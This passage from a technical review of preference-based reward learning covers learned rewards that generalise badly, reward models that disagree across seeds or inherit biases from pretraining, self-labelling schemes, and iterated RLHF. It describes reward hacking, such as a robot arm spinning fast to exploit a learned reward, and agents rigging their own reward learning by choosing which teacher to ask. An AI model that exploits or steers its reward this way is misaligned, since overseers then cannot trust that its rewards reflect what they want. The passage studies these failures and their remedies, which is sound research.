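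In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher an arm moves its tip to a target, in Feeding a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward and added varying amounts of noise to its actions, much as D-REX does with a clone. A program then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of runs. That is the number of pairs 324 runs can form, so the data cover less behaviour than the figure suggests.

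| Task | Unseen pairs ordered correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The success figures are averages over three training runs. On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 under it. Reinforcement learning had found the behaviour the reward model scored highest, spinning the arm very fast, so poor search does not explain why the policies failed.

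The cause resembles that of the circles in the linear example. Joint speed correlated slightly with true reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The training runs were never very fast, so this did little harm until the policy reached speeds outside the data. Removing the features unrelated to the true reward greatly improved the policy, and each one left in made it worse. In Feeding, the misleading feature was relevant to the task. Most training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the patient's head.

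These models had learned from correct labels and ordered almost all unseen pairs correctly, so a model can get the order right and still give wrong rewards elsewhere. Tien and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels make the problem worse. They simulated several kinds of imperfect teacher, including one that was Boltzmann-rational and one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on unseen pairs remained high, but the policies became much worse.

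They then used EPIC, a standard measure of the distance between reward functions, to compare the learned rewards with the true ones. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than those learned without noise on the states in the training data, but further from it on the states that the policies later visited. This is the closest evidence in these experiments that mistakes about order spread to other behaviour. However, these mistakes were scattered among mostly correct labels, whereas a locked-in order is a consistent error that no label contradicts.

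### Reward models that differ only by seed

If starting weights determine the rewards that the data don't, then reward models with different random starts should agree on familiar behaviour and disagree elsewhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

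The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful answers, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Each model then picked the best of 16 new outputs. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time on both tasks, at every size. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed far more often than chance, and some of the disagreements may have been near ties.

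Eisenstein and colleagues also ran a test that is less sensitive to ties, using one reward model to choose an output and the others to score it. Models with a different pretraining seed from the chooser gave the output significantly lower scores than models with the same seed did, and this difference persisted in the largest models. When they trained a summarising policy on one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar.

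This fits the idea that random differences persist on inputs the training data don't cover. It doesn't show that training amplifies them, because it compares only finished models. The pretraining seed also determined which text each copy was trained on, so starting weights can't explain all the differences. Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced less disagreement, which suggests that most of the variation was already in the language model before reward training began.

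A more recent experiment reports variation from reward training alone. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, Gemma 2B, with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. But if one model scores every answer to a question 5 points higher than another does, the two still rank the answers identically, so the spread of scores for a single answer is weak evidence of how often the ten models would rank answers differently. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided such offsets by adding a small penalty that keeps the two rewards in each training pair centred on zero.

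Banerjee and colleagues also simulated the harm noisy rewards can do. A policy chose among three options using rewards with random errors, and the reward estimate for the worst option was the least reliable. In 39% of 1,000 trials, the policy did worse than choosing uniformly at random. This fell to 0.15% when the policy gave less weight to unreliable estimates. In practice, they estimate reliability from the disagreement between several reward models, which can't reveal an error that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging over several models reduced reward hacking, but some faults remained because every model in the group made the same mistake.

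### Preferences inherited from a language model

Reward models that start from the same language model are likely to share errors. The language model has already learned a lot about which words go together, so the reward models' initial preferences need not be random. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of language models. It recorded the reward each one gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

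Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, even before any instruction training.

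To rule out differences in reward training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed constant. In runs with other amounts of data, removing most of the difference took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's language model Qwen. A pair of reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included a term that preserves the language model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

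These initial preferences persisted but did not grow. The earlier calculations would predict this, because these models were trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no self-reinforcing term. The narrowing may have stopped because few comparisons between full answers bear on whether "love" should beat "freedom". Neither word is the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the preference was inherited but not that it is a mistake.

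When reward models start from random weights, the Sum-of-Choices loop favours the hurried demonstration in some training runs and the careful one in others, so training several reward models would reveal the problem. Reward models built on the same language model could instead inherit its preferences and all strengthen the same order. That order might also be right more often than chance, since the language model was presumably trained on text that describes clean tables as better than dirty ones.

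*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how often an early order survives. It compares a reward model's scores for 160,800 pairs of answers before and after the model trained on human judgements of those same pairs. Before this training, the model had learned only from other datasets and agreed with the human judgements on 57% of the pairs; afterwards it agreed on 74%. Of the pairs it had ordered wrongly at first, 41% were still wrong at the end, almost three times the 14% of initially correct pairs that had become wrong.

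Much of this persistence may come from doubtful human labels. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers independently, its judgments matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. The reward model's order may therefore have been defensible in some of the apparent errors. Doubtful labels are less of a problem for Christian and colleagues' controlled comparison, because both of their models learned from the same labels and differed only in the language model they started from.

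## Reward models trained on their own labels

Comparisons from outside the model reduced the inherited preferences of Christian and colleagues' reward models. In self-labelling, the comparisons come from the model's own scores, so nothing outside the model corrects a wrong ranking. Engineers accept this risk because human labels are expensive. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that having a person compare two summaries costs about $0.67, while scoring an example with the reward model costs about a hundredth of a cent.

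### One pair and four labels

Suppose the hurried run leads the careful run by a reward gap of $g$, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a probability of $\sigma(g)$ of winning. Let the label $q$ be the probability of a hurried win that training aims for. If the two rewards can move freely, the gap changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2\,\bigl(q - \sigma(g)\bigr)$$

The table shows one training step with a step size of 0.5, starting from a wrong gap of 1.

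| Source of the label | Label | Gap after the step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| The same, sharpened by doubling the gap | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| The model's own winner, as a hard label | 1 | 1.27 |
| The teacher, who prefers the careful run | 0 | 0.27 |

The first label has no effect because it equals the model's prediction, which makes the gradient zero. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about language models that learn from their own rewards. If a model is trained to reproduce the reward differences it already computes, leaving it unchanged is a perfect solution.

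Hard self-labelling rounds the probability up to 1, which creates a gradient that widens the gap at every step, whether or not the model's preference is correct. Small gaps grow fastest because the model's prediction is furthest from the hard label. Even a very slight initial preference therefore becomes a definite order almost immediately. One step widens a gap of 0.001 to 0.5, but would widen it to at most 0.00125 under the Sum-of-Choices loss.

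Many methods drop the pairs the model is unsure about and use hard labels for the rest. Training then widens the large gaps between paired scores and leaves the small ones as they are. This helps only if the model ranks pairs with large gaps correctly more often than pairs with small ones. But an untrained model can have large gaps for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a tiny difference in score per step that adds up over 1,000 steps.

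When rewards can be adjusted freely, only the teacher's label can reverse the order of a pair. A model trained on its own labels therefore ends with the same share of correctly ordered pairs as it started with.

### Where an improvement could come from

A real network can do better than that because it scores every pair with the same weights, so training on one pair affects the others. Suppose the teacher cares only about the area wiped, and the reward is a weighted sum of area and speed, with both weights starting at 1. In the first pair of runs, the better run wipes 2 units more at the same speed, so the model correctly scores it 2 higher. In the second pair, the better run wipes 1 unit more but is slower by 1.5, so the model wrongly scores it 0.5 lower.

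A filter that keeps only pairs with gaps above 1 keeps the first pair. Its pseudo-label is correct, and training on it raises the weight on area. After seven steps with a step size of 0.5, that weight passes 1.5 and the model also ranks the second pair correctly. Training on a correct judgement with a large gap has corrected a wrong one with a small gap, without any label from the teacher.

If both weights start at −1 instead, the model puts the first pair in the wrong order by a margin of 2 and the second in the right order by a margin of 0.5. The filter again keeps the first pair, but its pseudo-label is now wrong, and after the same seven steps the model puts the second pair in the wrong order too.

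Every random initialization is as likely as the one with the signs of its last layer flipped, which gives the opposite pseudo-labels. Each training step preserves this symmetry, so the two models end up ranking the demonstrations in opposite orders. If one ranks 90% of pairs correctly, the other ranks 10% correctly, so the average accuracy over random initializations is 50% after any number of rounds.

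None of the papers on self-labelling below makes this argument. It holds for both deep and linear networks, for both AdamW and plain gradient descent, and for any filter that treats both directions of a gap alike. It assumes that the model trains only on its own labels. Adding comparisons that rank the teacher's demonstrations above the agent's runs would break the symmetry. This could also put the demonstrations in the right order, if the feature that separates them from the runs, such as wiped area, also separates better demonstrations from worse ones.

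### What the guarantees require

Huang and colleagues give a theorem that self-labelling never lowers a reward model's accuracy and that the accuracy converges. Its two main assumptions are that the initial model judges more than half of answers correctly and that more than half of the labels that pass the confidence filter are correct. A randomly initialized model doesn't reliably meet the first assumption, since it is as likely to start below 50% accuracy as above it.

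The proof is also weaker than the theorem. Its only basis for concluding that retraining improves the model is that the selected labels are likely to be correct. Labels that are 51% correct satisfy the second assumption, but training on them would probably make a model with 70% accuracy worse. Huang and colleagues concede that their method still needs a rigorous analysis, and one of their training rounds reduced accuracy.

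Self-rewarding language models write several answers to a prompt, rank those answers themselves, train on the ranking and repeat. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that how much a single round can achieve depends critically on the initial model's quality, but that this dependence decays exponentially over several rounds. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. If each round halved the initial model's influence, five rounds would leave about 3% of it. They attribute the decay to training dynamics that move the model towards internal stability and consistency.

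The guarantee can't carry over to an untrained reward model that learns only from its own labels. If every initial preference is reversed, training can produce an equally stable and consistent model that ranks every pair the opposite way, so the effect of the initial preferences never disappears. Any proof that self-labelling finds the correct ranking must therefore assume something that distinguishes it from incorrect ones. Pretraining could provide this for a language model if it makes good answers more probable than bad ones before self-labelling begins.

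### Starting from a few true labels

Huang and colleagues' own method, Self-Evolved Reward Learning, begins with true labels. They trained a reward model on 15% of a labelled dataset, had it score the remaining pairs, and retrained it on the pairs that passed a filter. In the early rounds, a pair passed if the model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. This filter is lenient, since a reward gap of about 0.4 can be enough to pass it. In the third round, they switched to pairs whose two probabilities differed by more than 30 percentage points, to train on harder cases.

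The experiments used three language models and four datasets. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the reward model built on Llama 3 8B ordered correctly. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of chatbot answers.

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | After self-labelling | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summarize | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
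| StackOverflow | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, self-labelling added 7.9 points on average. Gains were largest in the first round, averaging 4.5 points over three of the datasets, and smallest in the second, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak second round to the filter, which kept selecting easy pairs that the model had already learned. The one-pair equation predicts the same slowdown, because a hard label barely changes a gap that is already large.

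The models that made these gains started out better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. The weakest seed model ordered 55.8% of pairs correctly at first and reached 65.5%. A small initial advantage was therefore enough, which fits the toy example, where correct judgements with large gaps repair other judgements.

These models learned from more human judgement than the 15% of human labels used in reward training. Before that training, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each language model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of the preference data. The model trained on all the labels was fine-tuned the same way, so the comparison between the columns is fair. But the experiment doesn't show that 15% of the labels would be enough without this fine-tuning.

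Some of the improvement may also have come from additional training rather than better labels. On StackOverflow, the seed model already matched the model trained on all the data, and self-labelling still added 1.8 points. A control that trained the seed model for longer on its original labels would have helped separate the two effects.

On HH-RLHF, a seed set labelled by a stronger model, GPT-4o, gave an accuracy of 67.6%, about a percentage point below a human-labelled seed set. Starting with 60% of the human labels and adding self-labelling gave 71.8%, slightly more than using all the human labels without self-labelling.

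### Agreement with an earlier version

CREAM tries to detect bad pseudo-labels by comparing two successive versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned self-rewarding language models of about 7 billion parameters on roughly 3,400 human-annotated examples. In every later round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. Its reward for each answer was the log ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before that fine-tuning. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a training pair.

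The previous version of the model then ranks the same five answers. Five answers form ten pairs, and the consistency rate $C$ is the share of those pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. CREAM uses $C$ as the label $q$ for the model's preferred answer. In the one-pair equation, the gap then settles at

$$g = \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

and stops growing. If the two versions agree on 92% of pairs, the gap settles at 2.4. If they agree on half, it shrinks to zero, because half is what two unrelated rankings would produce.

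When consistency is below one half, the label favours the answer the model prefers less. This may have happened in CREAM's first round, for which Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39 in one place and 0.73 in another. At 0.39, training would have pushed slightly against the model's own ranking.

The next table gives average accuracy on five tests of science questions, social reasoning and school mathematics, after two rounds of self-rewarding. The fixed label is a single value of $q$ that Wang and colleagues picked by trying several. The last row uses a specialised reward model and the tests' own answer labels instead of self-ranking.

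| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Hard self-labels | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| Fixed soft label | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| CREAM | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| Outside labels | 82.1 | 59.4 |

Llama-2, the weaker model, lost 9 points with hard self-labels. Llama-3 gained a little at first, but its score then fell from 81.0 to 68.6 over four further rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more rounds overcome a poor start, although these models may not satisfy the conditions of Fu and colleagues' theorem. CREAM kept Llama-3 at 82.7 over the same number of rounds.

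CREAM mainly kept Llama-2 from getting worse, raising its score by only about one point, while outside labels raised it by 10. A fixed soft label did almost as well as CREAM without comparing versions of the model. Llama-3 gained more from that comparison and scored higher with CREAM than with outside labels, which suggests that the method needs a model whose rankings are already fairly good.

For one round, Wang and colleagues also used the outside reward model as the second opinion instead of the previous version. Llama-2's average rose from 48.8 to 50.2, while Llama-3's stayed about the same. The independent second opinion was therefore more useful to Llama-2, whose rankings were less reliable.

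### A second model

Two models can also check each other while they train. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, studied a close relative of self-labelling, in which the labels come from outside but some are wrong, and the reward model is used to choose which to keep. The usual method drops the pairs with the highest loss. If the model wrongly scores the hurried run 2 points above the careful one, a label favouring the hurried run has a loss of 0.13, while a label favouring the careful run has a loss of 2.13. The filter would keep the wrong label and drop the one that could have corrected the model, a problem Zhang and colleagues call confirmation bias.

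In Collaborative Reward Modeling, two reward models go through each batch of data separately. Each selects the 70–80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on that selection, much as in co-training. The method also sorts the pairs by reward gap before each pass, largest first, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama 3 3B on HH-RLHF, with the original labels and with 40% of them reversed at random. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test set.

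| Training | Original labels | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no filter | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Model filters its own data | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Easy pairs first, no filter | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Second model filters | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Second model filters, easy pairs first | 77.6 | 74.4 |

Filtering by a second model beat self-filtering by 4 to 5 points, which supports the claim that self-selection reinforces errors. Self-filtering still did better than no filter, so the bias reduced the benefit of filtering but didn't eliminate it. With 40% of the labels reversed, the full method's advantage on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself was only about one point.

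The two models need to interact during training. Averaging two separately trained reward models gave a score of 68.8, whereas the two collaborating models scored 76.4 and 77.6 on their own.

This method should handle random reversals better than any other kind of error. Most of the labels are still right, so both models learn the majority pattern and give the reversed pairs a high loss. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% were reversed, but even an ordinary reward model reached 78%. If both models shared a wrong order, however, labels that support it would have a low loss in both.

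Starting both models from the same language model makes such shared errors more likely. A pair of one Llama and one Qwen of the same size scored 78.8 on RewardBench, compared with 77.6 for two Llamas and 77.2 for two Qwens. The gain is small and could be due to chance, but RewardBench isn't designed to reveal preferences that come from a particular language model.

### Votes and memory

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement within a model with agreement over time. Its reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. It judges each pair eight times, with some randomness in the wording. Votes for one answer count as +1 and votes for the other as −1. The average vote is added to the average of the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum is the pseudo-label. If the sum is zero, the pair has no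 effect in that round.

This memory can make the first label very hard to reverse. Suppose the first label favours the hurried run, so the past average is +1. In the next round, seven of the eight votes go to the careful run. The round's average is −0.75, so its sum with the past average is still +0.25, and training penalises those seven votes. Even a unanimous vote for the careful run would only bring the sum to zero. Changing the label would take a second such round, and Liang and colleagues trained for only four passes over the data.

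On five test sets, ConsistRM raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 68.6 to 71.0 and that of Qwen3-8B from 70.9 to 73.5. Training on labels from a plain majority vote added only 0.9 and 0.8 points. Reinforcement learning on true labels added 1.2 and 1.6 points, but that comparison favours ConsistRM because it also gave a small bonus to critiques that resembled each other. Without the bonus, the self-labelled models gained 1.7 and 1.3 points, about as much as the models trained on true labels.

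The 8B model scored 70.4 when Liang and colleagues removed the memory, slightly below its score before training, and 72.3 when they removed the current votes instead. With memory alone, the rule can never change a pair's first label, so the second run should be equivalent to training on the initial model's fixed judgements. Lock-in evidently helped here because the initial model's preferences were mostly good and letting the labels drift did more harm than keeping them.

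Liang and colleagues used true labels to choose the training data, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every example that the model judged correctly all eight times, which left 10,000 to 13,000 examples, depending on the model. These were the harder examples, so their pseudo-labels were probably less accurate than those for the full dataset would have been.

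Part of the improvement came from making the judgements less dependent on the order of the answers. A judge with position bias favours whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.9 on two test sets under a stricter score, which counts a judgement as right only if it stays right when the answers are swapped. Training on true labels raised this to 61.3, and ConsistRM raised it to 65.2. Checking for agreement can reveal position bias because the model's judgements contradict each other.

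### Errors that every version shares

Agreement among a model's votes can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model picks the right answer to a pair 70% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time. On a pair where it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. With more votes, the majority label approaches the hard label from the one-pair example, which is whichever answer the model prefers. Liang and colleagues note that voting can also produce a false consensus when a model's outputs are highly correlated.

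CREAM's figures suggest that successive versions share most of their errors. The second and third versions agreed on 92% of pairs, but ranking accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests was no higher than 70%. The two measurements used different pairs. If the pairs had been the same and both versions had been 70% accurate, both would have been wrong on 26% of pairs, out of the 30% that each got wrong. Two versions with independent errors would have agreed on only 58% of pairs and both been wrong on 9%.

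How much a filter based on agreement improves the labels depends on how many errors the two versions share. Keeping only the pairs on which both versions agree would raise label accuracy from 70% to 84% if their errors were independent, but only to 72% if they shared errors as above. High agreement between versions may therefore be a bad sign, because the later version may have copied the earlier one's mistakes.

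Another possible remedy, restarting from new random weights, erases the old reward gaps, but the old order returns if the new model trains on pseudo-labels from the old one. Only preferences that never became labels disappear, such as those on pairs the filter left out, and the new weights replace them with other random ones. Restarting worked in Sasaki and Yamashina's cloning algorithm because every round also used the teacher's recorded actions.

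The symmetry argument applies to all of these remedies. Reversing the signs of two untrained reward models leaves their agreement unchanged, and the same is true of a model and its earlier version, or of several models taking a majority vote. Each remedy can make the labels more consistent, but none can raise average accuracy above 50% when the models start from random weights.

A few true comparisons can show whether a network's initial ordering is better or worse than its reverse. Suppose an untrained network orders either 70% or 30% of pairs correctly, and nobody knows which. An engineer could test it on nine pairs that the teacher has ranked and reverse the sign of every reward if the network gets most of them wrong. If the nine results are independent, this picks the better ordering 90% of the time. The test helps little when the network starts near 50%, because its ordering and the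 reverse are about equally bad.

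## Pipelines that retrain the reward model and the policy in turn

The Sum-of-Choices loop often stalls when the set of trajectories is fixed. In the earlier example with a small initial gap, training gave the hurried run a reward of 2.41, the careful run 1.69 and the clumsy run −4, and the gap of 0.72 between the hurried and careful runs then hardly grew. In iterated reward learning, the policy trains on these rewards and produces new trajectories. The next round of reward-model training includes these trajectories, which can restart the loop.

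### How a new trajectory restarts the loop

The total upward push on the demonstrations equals $\alpha$, the combined choice probability of the agent's trajectories. With the clumsy run alone, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{2.41} + e^{1.69} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.001$$

Suppose the retrained arm now produces a run that the reward model also scores at 2.41. Adding this run gives

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{2.41} + e^{-4}}{2e^{2.41} + e^{1.69} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.40$$

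The hurried run still gets 67% of the push and the careful run 33%, so the gap widens about 360 times as fast as before.

The table shows how this example develops over three rounds if every reward can move freely, each later round adds one run that scores as high as the favoured demonstration, and training stops when the loss returns to about 0.001.

| Round | Gap at the start | $\alpha$ at the start | Gap at the end |
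|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.49 | 6.7 |

With a step size of 0.5, the three rounds take roughly 3,300 steps, whereas on fixed data the gap took about 50 million steps to reach 5.4.

The loop keeps restarting because the loss ranks every agent trajectory below the demonstrations, however well the arm wipes. A competent policy therefore keeps $\alpha$ high. Brown and colleagues' cheetah settings imply about 220 added runs per round. If a round added that many runs at 2.41, $\alpha$ would be 0.99.

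### When the new trajectory reverses the preference

The same update also pushes the new run down, with a weight of 0.40. If that run resembles the hurried demonstration, shared weights pull the demonstration down with it. The earlier equation with overlaps shows which effect is larger. Let $\rho$ measure how much more the new run resembles the hurried demonstration than the careful one, on a scale where 0 means it resembles both equally and 1 is the value for an exact copy of the hurried run. In the earlier notation, $\rho = (h_1 - h_2)/(k - c)$, and the gap equation becomes

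$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \alpha\,(k - c)\left[\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) - \rho\right]$$

The gap $g$ widens if $\tanh(g/2)$ is greater than $\rho$ and narrows otherwise. At a gap of 0.72, any $\rho$ above 0.35 is enough to narrow it. At a gap of 3.3 the threshold is 0.93, and at 6.7 it is 0.998.

An exact copy narrows the gap whatever its size, but slowly if the gap is large. With $k = 1$ and $c = 0$, it removes a gap of 0.72 in about five steps, a gap of 5 in about 310 and a gap of 10 in about 44,000. The agent is therefore more likely to undo an initial preference if it learns to imitate the favoured demonstration before the gap has grown.

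A high-scoring run need not resemble either demonstration. In the linear example with contact, circles and strokes, circling in the air shares with the hurried run the feature that distinguishes the hurried run from the careful one, so $\rho$ is 1 and training narrows the gap. Suppose instead that the arm knocks over a cup, and the random starting weight on that feature is large. This run overlaps with neither demonstration, so $\rho$ is 0 and the loop restarts at full strength. Lock-in is favoured by independent rewards, large early gaps and agents that reach high scores through behaviour absent from the demonstrations.

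Copying can reverse a wrong order, but the reversal doesn't depend on which demonstration is better. If the careful run had been ahead, an agent that copied it would have lowered its reward in the same way. When the agent's data contain exact copies of both demonstrations, the Sum-of-Choices loss favours the one copied less often, or neither if the numbers of copies are equal. The order could therefore keep reversing between rounds, as the policy copies the demonstration with the higher reward and training then lowers that reward.

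### Agents that choose what to learn

In this loop, the policy maximises the current reward and influences the next reward model as a side effect. An agent that took this influence into account might exploit it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward and maximise it at the same time.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable, because the expected learned reward depends on the agent's policy. If the parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know what they think, the process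 is uninfluenceable, because the environment alone determines the right reward and the agent's actions only provide evidence about it.

Agents were trained on a small grid with the parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew this. Until it asked one of them, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so it valued fetching the money at 4.9. The agent went straight for the money and earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward, when it could have earned 0.9. In another version, the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, which lost reward under both careers.

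One proposed remedy is to learn the reward that the teacher would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the answer the teacher actually gives.

The Sum-of-Choices pipeline is riggable, since the agent's trajectories enter the loss and change the learned reward. But making it uninfluenceable would not prevent lock-in, because Armstrong and colleagues' condition rules out influence by the agent and doesn't require the learned reward to be correct. A reward model whose preference order came entirely from its starting weights would satisfy the condition.

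### Policies that ignore their influence

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They argue that repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward model learned from human judgements, goes wrong because the policy ignores its effect on the next reward model.

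Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's outputs. If $J$ is the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour, a policy that looks ahead maximises $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\phi J$$

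Standard algorithms follow only the first term. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term, measures how a change in the policy changes the retrained reward model and thus the policy's future reward. They show that including it is equivalent to training on an adjusted reward. In their simplest approximation, the adjustment for an output with learned reward $r$ and true utility $U$ is proportional to $-(r - U)$, so an overrated output gets a penalty, because retraining will lower its score, and an underrated one gets a bonus.

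Looking ahead helps here because the agent can't affect the labels themselves, but it is risky in Armstrong and colleagues' examples, where the agent can. In Gauthier and colleagues' basic model, every output is labelled with its true utility. If the reward model has an adjustable constant term and retraining minimises its squared error without a penalty, its errors on the policy's outputs average zero. The average reward after retraining then equals the average true utility, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' example of the child, the child can affect the label by choosing between two parents who give different answers.

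Their simplest simulation also implies an exact case of lock-in, although Gauthier and colleagues don't present it as one. The policy chooses an action $y$, a list of 50 numbers of which only three affect the true utility. The reward model scores it as $w \cdot y$. Its weights $w$ start near 1 for the three relevant numbers and at small random values for the other 47. Large actions carry a cost of $\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert y \rVert^2$, so the best action under the current reward is $y = w/\kappa$. The reward model then learns from the true utility of that action. With step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, its new weights are

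$$w' = (1-\lambda)\,w - 2\eta\,(w \cdot y - U)\,y = \left[1 - \lambda - \frac{2\eta}{\kappa}(w \cdot y - U)\right] w$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so retraining rescales all the weights by the same factor. If an irrelevant weight starts at a tenth of a relevant one, it stays at a tenth after any number of rounds, even though every label is correct. The policy only takes the action that the reward model already scores highest, and a label for that action gives no information about the weights' relative sizes.

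This result requires the policy to find the exact optimum and never explore. If its actions varied randomly, the labels would also contain information about other directions. In the published simulation, the policy took one gradient step per round, and its actions moved further in the irrelevant directions while the true utility fell.

### Collapse in larger models

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a small neural reward model, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, over 4,000 rounds. Each round added five new samples to a store that kept only the latest 50. The ordinary policy remained far from the best action. Increasing the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the failure, as did keeping all past data with the original network. Keeping the latest 500 samples did not help consistently.

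These results are more consistent with forgetting and limited capacity than with lock-in. In the informal account of the failure, the reward model may correct an overrated region, but by then the policy has moved to another one. This produces a succession of different errors rather than preserving the same one, as lock-in would. The main text instead describes retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. The experiments track the policy's true utility and don't show whether any individual error grows.

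The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any dataset. Gauthier and colleagues checked the mathematical condition behind that assumption at 81 points in the neural-network simulation, and it failed at all of them.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, and a second copy of the language model supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model. Another model judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false beliefs. A policy trained with the steering correction beat the ordinary one on 440 questions, lost on 256 and tied on 121. But this correction used the true preferences to choose among the eight answers, and ordinary training did not, so the lead can't be attributed to foresight alone. A version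 of the correction that didn't use the true preferences won by 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Each method had only one training run.

### When the starting point matters

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds of one such method, identity preference optimisation. In the paper's model, the current policy supplies some of the outputs for the next comparisons and shifts the reference policy that the next update must stay close to.

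Their update becomes very simple when there are only two possible outputs. Let $x_t$ be the logarithm of the odds that the policy wipes carefully rather than hurriedly in round $t$, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for a fixed reference policy. If people prefer the careful run with probability $p$, then

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,x_{\text{ref}} + b\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $a$ sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and $b$ is the strength of the update. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $b = 1$. If the reference is always the current policy ($a = 1$), each round adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so a policy that starts at 100 to 1 against the careful run favours it after 12 rounds. Every round brings new evidence that the careful run is better, which the Sum-of-Choices loss never receives.

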